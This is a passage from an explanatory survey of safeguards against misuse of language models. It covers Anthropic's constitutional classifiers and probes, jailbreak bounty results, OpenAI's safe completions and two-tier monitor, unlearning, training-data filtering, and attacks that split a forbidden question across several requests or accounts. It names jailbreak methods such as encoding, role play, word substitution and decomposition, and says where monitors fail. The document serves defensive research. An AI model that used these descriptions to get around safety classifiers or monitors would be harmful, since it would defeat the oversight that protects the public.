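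No single system has been shown to achieve all the best figures from this work, because participants in the bounty programme never attacked the version with the low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also trained an improved version on the bounty system's rules. The three versions compare as follows.

| Version | Subject of the rules | Attacks used in the test | Result | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
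|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People adapting their attacks for two months | No universal jailbreak | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | Same as the prototype | Stored prompts from the bounty programme | Fewer successes than against the prototype | About 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Automated, held-out attempts | Over 95% refused | 0.38 points more refusals |

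The middle row suggests that Anthropic could greatly reduce refusals without reopening the gaps that the bounty participants had used. It can't show what those participants would have found if they had attacked the improved version.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer had passed. Sharma and colleagues report that 339 participants got past at least the first question, and they count more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

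For the first five days, nobody passed every level. Four entrants did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions and a prompt containing parts of the answer for the last one. The other two answered all the questions, but neither had one method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total. Successful methods included encoding the text, role play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. The training data was supposed to cover all these known techniques in some form.

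The demonstration proved that somebody could find a universal jailbreak for a Constitutional Classifier, a question the bounty programme had left open. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four successful entrants each worked for at least 33 hours, and for 50 on average. Even after getting answers to seven questions, each needed at least three hours of active work to get the eighth. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader.

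Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have found this harder. The grader gave immediate expert feedback, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same system. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers, and retrained the classifiers once it saw a new method. Both points are fair, but they apply less to someone who receives a finished jailbreak from an expert, since that person would need feedback only to adapt it to new questions.

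The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question, apparently because it was a safety-trained model. Anthropic found that correcting the grading would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes, and most people whose submissions the grader refused tried again.

The jailbroken answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's, averaging about 4.8 rubric points over the eight questions compared with about 7.0. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, and most average scores were only slightly above the pass mark, so the gap may reflect the contest's rules more than jailbreaks making the answers worse. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones.

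### First use in a released model

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), was the first model Anthropic released under its stricter safety standard, AI Safety Level 3. The standard applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out and applied the standard as a precaution. Constitutional Classifiers were the central safeguard against misuse.

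The constitution now had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but were also relevant to weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly concerned about long projects, so it did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the formula of a well-known poison. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checked their identity, security and record of following its rules before granting one.

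These classifiers were again different from the ones people had attacked. Anthropic says they were smaller than those in the public demonstration and had a lower target for false positives, and warns that this might make them less robust. In Anthropic's tests before release, however, the new system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 automated attempts on 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the bounty. Both tests used stored attacks. Red teamers found a few jailbreaks, but most produced badly degraded answers.

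Anthropic also checked whether it could retrain quickly. It split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red teaming by date, generated variants of the older ones and trained a classifier on them. Attack success on the newer prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The update also raised false positives on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

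Anthropic then ran a small trial to test how much a jailbreak helped beginners. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience of biology, to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus, and biosecurity experts graded the plans. Eight people had only web search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with web search, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

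If that result held generally, a successful jailbreak would be much less dangerous than it sounds. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the people with the jailbreak tool had technical problems, so Anthropic gave them an extra day. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that others would weaken the model as much.

Anthropic interpreted its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and did not claim that the safeguards would stop everyone. It predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. This prediction depends on Anthropic hearing about a public jailbreak soon after it appears and usually being able to fix it within days.

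## 2025: partial answers and removed knowledge

Constitutional Classifiers either let the whole answer through or cut it off. Developers can also train the model to answer in less detail, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that there is less to withhold. Detailed studies of both approaches appeared in August 2025.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced partial answers with its model GPT-5, under the name safe completions. In ordinary refusal training, a model learns to judge from the request whether to help, and then helps fully or not at all. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that the result can depend arbitrarily on wording. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework material in two wordings. It answered one request in full and refused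 the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. At least one of those responses was wrong, because both requests sought the same information.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request along with OpenAI's relevant written policy, and reasons about the policy before answering. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being given it. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without working details to a request on a restricted subject, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

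The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One grader gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it follows the policy and 0 means a serious violation. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. A safe alternative can earn a high h even if it does not answer the original question. The reward is

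r = h · s.

OpenAI's policy gives the example of a question about car thieves' most effective methods, which a worried owner, a novelist or a thief might ask. The policy permits only a broad overview of well-known methods. The comparison below of three possible answers uses invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a particular car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
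| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The overview gets the highest reward whoever is asking. Refusal training would have favoured one of the first two answers, depending on how the question sounded.

However, the formula can favour an answer that breaks the policy over one that follows it. Suppose a fourth answer goes slightly beyond the policy and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.85 for safety. Its reward is about 0.77, higher than the overview's. Training therefore keeps the model within the policy only if the safety grader gives even small violations a much lower score.

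Apparent intent still matters in one case, when a user says outright that they want to hurt someone. The policy then requires the model to refuse, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which a model sorted by apparent intent. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

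| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Ambiguous | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Harmful | Similar | 10 points higher | More than 1 point higher |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method. In that comparison, the safety gain came on ambiguous requests, where refusal training depends on a guess about what the user wants. The new version did slightly worse on harmful requests about crime, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. Its large gain in helpfulness on harmful requests is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer that offers only safety education. A model can therefore gain a point by adding some advice to its refusals.

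When the new models did give unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the others as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other 30% of the time.

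These are all OpenAI's own results, and the prompts came from ordinary users rather than from people trying to break this defence. The graders work only during training. Once the model is in use, giving partial answers is a learned behaviour, like refusing, and a jailbreak may well get past both.

### Is a general answer a safe one?

An independent test had less favourable results. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each containing a harmless, an ambiguous and a harmful version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. They ran 20 models on the prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. When unsafe answers counted as zero, average helpfulness was 0.42 out of 1. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored highest at 0.56, although it had also helped to write the prompts.

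The most awkward result for safe completions is that the grader judged 58% of general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. Leaving out the steps may not help much if the answer still explains which weakness to exploit. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, only 19% of the answers were judged unsafe. For the car question, this could mean explaining how an owner can check their own car's security.

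The 58% figure has two limitations. The models chose how to answer, so they may have given general answers to the riskiest requests. The grader also used its own scale of harm, whereas OpenAI's policy explicitly permits some general answers on risky subjects. Part of the figure may therefore reflect a disagreement about which answers are acceptable.

The effect of wording is harder to explain away. Given five wordings of the same ambiguous request, models answered all five safely in only 53% of cases. In 25% of cases, they gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers, the inconsistency that Yuan and colleagues had found in o3.

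Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the ambiguous prompts that had led to unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal for prompts it had previously answered with unsafe detail. It could apparently recognise the risk when asked, but had not limited its original answers accordingly.

Some researchers prefer to improve the refusal without changing when the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals.

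### Unlearning and how the knowledge returns

A partial answer leaves the withheld knowledge in the model, whereas unlearning aims to remove it after training. RMU, a well-known unlearning method from 2024, uses two collections of text. It trains the model to keep its internal activations the same on text about subjects it should retain, and pushes them towards a random pattern on text it should forget, so that the later layers receive noise. Circuit breaking, another method from 2024, pushes the activations for dangerous text away from their original direction.

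These methods can greatly lower a model's scores on dangerous subjects, but the knowledge is easy to restore. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model treated with RMU on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model that knowledge, so RMU must have left it in the model. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several other studies in which small or barely relevant datasets reversed unlearning.

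This is probably because hiding knowledge takes a smaller change to the model than erasing it, and training produces the smaller change. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to parts of the model that learn to suppress the knowledge while leaving it intact. It proposes restricting how training can change the model so that these parts don't form, and reports better resistance to retraining than earlier methods had. Many earlier methods failed when other researchers attacked them, so this claim needs independent testing.

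Retraining is mainly a problem for models that anyone can download. Someone who can only type prompts may still find an unlearned model harder to exploit.

### Filtering the training data

The alternative is never to teach the model the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology relevant to weapons. They used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to dangerous work but fairly harmless by itself.

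Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a classifier trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

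They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in a main stage and the rest in a final stage with more specialised text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first biology test showed the model all four options together. The second scored each option separately, which made it harder for the model to guess by comparing options. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

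| Filter | Biology, options together | Biology, options separate | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List of terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List only, then list and classifier in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the second biology test. They stayed about ten points above chance on the first, possibly because multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

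Filtering did little harm to general ability. Two of the filtered models improved slightly, but mostly on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence that filtering helps.

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted much longer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise their biology scores, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

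O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think the shortage of good training text may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers removed abusive text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to be abusive, or to comply with harmful requests, without any precise knowledge. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores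 on the biology tests.

### When the user supplies the missing text

Filtering removes facts, but a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Developers can't remove the ability to read a passage and draw conclusions from it without making the model useless for most other work. The same problem arises if the model can search the web.

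Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. That is true of an expert, but a beginner might not understand the document, and the model's explanation could then help a lot. Developers who run their own models could release a filtered model to everyone and give trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

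### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. One version of the method kept these tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them, while the other replaced them with a blank marker.

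Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in subjects further from medicine.

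Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much retraining text after token removal as after RMU. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU.

One worry about filtering is that a model trained without a subject may be unable to tell which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think refusal is easy to learn if the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. Such a model was poor at telling one medical speciality from another, so a developer could not easily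 allow some parts of a removed subject and forbid others.

These results are promising, but the models were tiny compared with commercial ones. Medicine also has a large vocabulary of its own, and dangerous knowledge in computer security may be much harder to separate from ordinary programming. Developers also differ in what they filter from training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before training, and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions.

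### Many permitted answers, one forbidden conclusion

A more basic objection to limits on information is that a user can piece together something forbidden from answers that each follow the rules. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that testing each answer separately therefore gives a false sense of safety.

They measure leakage by how much the answers increase a person's confidence in the forbidden conclusion. If p₀ is the probability that the person gave to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is

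p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm depends only on the ratio, so by itself it would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying by p₁ gives the second rise much more weight, as it should, because only the second leaves the person fairly sure.

Suppose a music festival will take place in one of eight towns, and its chatbot must not reveal which. It may answer practical questions, such as whether the town is on the coast, has a railway station or is in the north. If each answer rules out half of the remaining towns, these three answers leak log₂ 8 = 3 bits in total, which is enough to identify the town.

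| Answers received | Towns left | Probability of the right town | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first answer looks almost harmless, but the third reveals the secret. A visitor who had already narrowed the choice to two towns would learn the secret from a single answer, which leaks 1 bit to them. A limit on how much each answer leaks therefore has to account for the best-informed person who might ask.

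Glukhov and colleagues tested this on real models. They had a small language model split forbidden WMDP questions into innocent-looking ones, put those to a larger model guarded by Llama Guard 3, and combine the replies. They compared this with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. With one attacking model, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR. Splitting also set off the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage on chemistry was smaller and, for that attacking model, not statistically significant.

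Splitting might have worked simply because the small model got more chances to think. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides some evidence against this, since splitting did worse than asking directly when the task was harmless. Still, multiple-choice questions are much easier than a long practical project, in which the attacker has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

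### The cost of limiting leakage

Glukhov and colleagues also ask what a guarantee would require. If no answer can leak more than ε on average, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero in the festival example because the secret determines every answer. The three answers, each leaking at most 1 bit, can therefore leak at most 3 bits in total, and they leak all 3.

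One way to enforce a lower limit is to leave some questions unanswered at random. The system gives a real answer with probability

t = ε / (the most that one answer could leak),

or always, if that fraction is above 1. To keep the average leakage from three festival questions below 0.75 bits, ε must be 0.25, so t is also 0.25. The chatbot would leave three questions in four unanswered. A family who only wanted to know whether to pack for the beach would usually get nothing, and the chatbot's usefulness on these questions would fall to a quarter. Even so, one visitor in 64 would get all three answers, because the limit applies only to the average.

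Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn, although a better method might waste fewer answers. The limit is strictest for users whose questions are closest to the forbidden subject. Differential privacy involves a similar trade-off.

The proof shows that a trade-off exists, but not how large it is in practice. A developer can't list every forbidden conclusion or know what each user already believes, so nobody can calculate ε for a real chatbot. Much of what leaks may also be in a library. How much the leak matters then depends on how much work the model saves an attacker in finding and combining the pieces.

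### Watching the account

The most practical defence is to judge a user's questions together. The festival chatbot could keep a record of each visitor's questions and stop before giving the third answer. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* tested two versions of this. One checked each user's most recent requests, which worked well if most of them were harmful, but an attacker could hide a few suspicious requests among many innocent ones. The other kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, so it handled this trick better.

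A system can also look for related requests across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations and shows the relevant groups to a model that judges the latest request. In a test on computer attacks with ten harmless conversations for every attacking one, the monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attack campaigns and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% and interrupted 2.7%. This is an improvement, but both monitors interrupt too many harmless conversations for everyday traffic. The paper concludes that this monitoring helps but does not solve the problem.

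Removing knowledge is another defence, because a model can't reveal specialised facts it never learned, however many questions somebody asks. It does not help when a harmful answer can be pieced together from ordinary facts that the developer wants the model to know.

Attackers can also use several accounts. Monitors that follow a single session can't link it to the attacker's next one, so *TwinGate* (2026) presents a defence for traffic that the developer can't trace to particular users. But if three festival visitors each ask one question and share the answers outside the service, the chatbot receives the same questions as it would from three strangers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this case. Stronger identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as three, but they reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users, and three real people could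 still pass them.

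## January 2026: classifiers that read the whole exchange and the model's internal state

After the public demonstration of February 2025, Anthropic kept testing its classifiers and found that judging requests and answers separately left two gaps. The input classifier missed harmful requests that attackers had split into harmless-looking pieces, and the output classifier missed answers whose meaning depended on the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which one classifier reads the request and answer together, a cascade reduces the computation, and a linear probe reads the guarded model's activations. As in 2025, Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from a written constitution.

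### Reading the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. As the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the request, and reuses its earlier computation as the 2025 output classifier did. A split request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer it, and an answer that depends on the request is easier to judge alongside that request.

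Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, without training it further for the task. The new system took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because the old pair used a smaller model to read the answers.

Paid red teamers then attacked both systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, but took 100 hours to find.

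Both systems used thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the new one wasn't simply stricter. But the test can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the request alongside the answer, because the classifier reading the answers was also larger. The old design was also tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the new one on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference mattered little, because earlier tests found that most of the protection came from the classifiers.

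### What a cascade saves

To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic built a cascade from a small exchange classifier and a larger one, and only the larger one can block an exchange. A false positive from the small classifier therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so Anthropic could set that classifier's threshold low.

Let c be the cost of the small classifier as a fraction of the large one's, and let e be the share of traffic that it passes on. The cost of the cascade, compared with running the large classifier on everything, is

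c + e.

Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. The small classifier was the obvious target for further savings, because halving its compute would reduce the total by about 38%, while halving the traffic it passed on would reduce it by only about 12%.

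In all, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from Anthropic's move to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and from more efficient software. The new large classifier alone cost about three times less than the old one. Multiplying that by the saving from the cascade gives a factor of about 7 rather than 5.4, so either the calculation leaves out some costs or the factor of three is rounded up.

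A cascade is also slightly easier to get past than its large classifier alone, because it blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. If the small one catches 98% of attacks and the large one 95%, the cascade catches between 93% and 95%, depending on how many attacks both miss. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from its own red teaming. The loss is therefore small for known kinds of attack, but it may be larger for new ones.

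### The linear probe

A linear probe costs very little because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. Every layer produces a list of them for each token, and Cunningham and colleagues joined the lists from all layers into one long list, ψ_t, for the token at position t. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score,

z_t = W · ψ_t + b,

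which it turns into a probability of harm in the same way as other classifiers. W is the list of weights and b is a constant, and training only has to find these. For Google's open model Gemma 3, in the version with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

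A probe that judges each token alone is easily misled by a single odd one. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

In an invented example, one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4 each. Alone, the token would give a probability of harm of over 99.9%, enough to stop the answer. The average over all 16 is −3.25, which gives about 4%. Averaging over far more or far fewer than 16 tokens worked less well, and a long average presumably dilutes short harmful passages as well as false alarms. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

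The other problem is that, as in 2025, every token has the label of the whole exchange, so ordinary training raises the probe's score for harmless openings that some harmful answers share. Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss so that the positions with the highest scores count most:

L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄_k).

Here ℓ is the usual classifier penalty and y is the label of the whole exchange. Both sums run over positions from the sixteenth token on, because earlier positions don't have a full average. The weights add up to 1.

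In an invented example with two positions, the probe scores the opening of an answer −3 and a later passage 3, which gives them weights of about 0.002 and 0.998. If the answer is harmful, the weighted penalty is only about 0.06, because the probe scored the harmful passage high and the opening's low score hardly counts. If the answer is harmless, the penalty is about 3.04, because the false alarm gets nearly all the weight. A plain average of the penalties would be about 1.55 in both cases. The weighted loss therefore lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score even when the answer later turns harmful, while heavily penalising confident false alarms that would cut off a good answer.

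Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used in training. Each change to the method reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also beat the cumulative maximum that Anthropic used in 2025. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

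Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were also less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, plausibly because both text classifiers are language models reading the same words, whereas the probe uses the guarded model's own processing. The combination's measured performance is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the averaging weights using the test data. They also used stored attacks and cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens.

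### The final system and its claims

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, processing real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the existing system. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the new system flagged 0.05%.

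The table shows the paper's comparison of the four systems, along with the counts behind the vulnerability rates and 95% intervals calculated from those counts. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
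| 2025 design | 100.0 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and plausible. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Because Opus 4 is a large model, the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the computation needed for a small one.

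The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues say the final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the intervals for all four systems overlap. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the 2025 design about 4% of the time. So there is moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to break than the old one, but almost no evidence about which newer design is hardest to break.

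These calculations are still too generous because they treat every attempt as independent. One skilled person makes thousands of related attempts, so one participant joining or leaving could change the count. Anthropic also changed the contest before testing the cascade and the final system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only some questions. Sending a prompt also no longer used up credits, which may have encouraged more careless attempts and so lowered the rate per thousand even if the classifiers were no better.

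The only successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum time of any system, but a minimum tends to be higher with fewer discoveries. The average time for the cascade was 33 hours.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues had measured for an earlier system on only 5,000 conversations. Against the baseline in the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system would refuse about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 380 for the exchange classifier and 360 for the cascade without a probe. Anthropic accepted these extra refusals because the final system used much less computation and was perhaps more robust. Its announcement describes the 0.05%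 as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which may include some that should have been refused.

No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but a bounty can miss weaknesses that more skilled or better equipped attackers find, as happened with the cascade without a probe. A version of the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper, calls that cascade "production-grade" and reports that no attack got answers to all eight questions with detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system also faced only about a third as many attempts as that cascade.

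### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI had used a different kind of cascade since 2025, when it began treating some of its models as highly capable in biology. A small classifier checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model classifies it under OpenAI's policy as help with weapons, practical help with high-risk dual-use work, or general scientific explanation. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, this system covers all traffic to the model's reasoning versions and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools, and final answers.

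Screening by topic is simpler than looking for jailbreaks from the start, as Anthropic's cascade does. The small classifier doesn't have to judge whether a question is dangerous, so it should depend less on being trained on the latest disguises. But every student's question about cells goes to the model that uses more compute, and a disguise that hides the subject gets past both tiers. Topic screening would also work poorly for computer security, where the corresponding topic might cover much of a service's programming traffic.

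OpenAI tested the two parts separately.

| Part | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the misses were unrelated, the two together would catch about 80% of dangerous exchanges. That is only a rough guide, because OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test hard, using borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It ran these tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat them for GPT-5. OpenAI also says it favoured recall over precision and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

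These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports recall on a fixed set of examples and Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand live attempts. OpenAI's monitor also has less to catch if the model itself gives acceptable answers. On difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, GPT-5 did so 92.1% of the time through its training alone.

### Probes on long prompts

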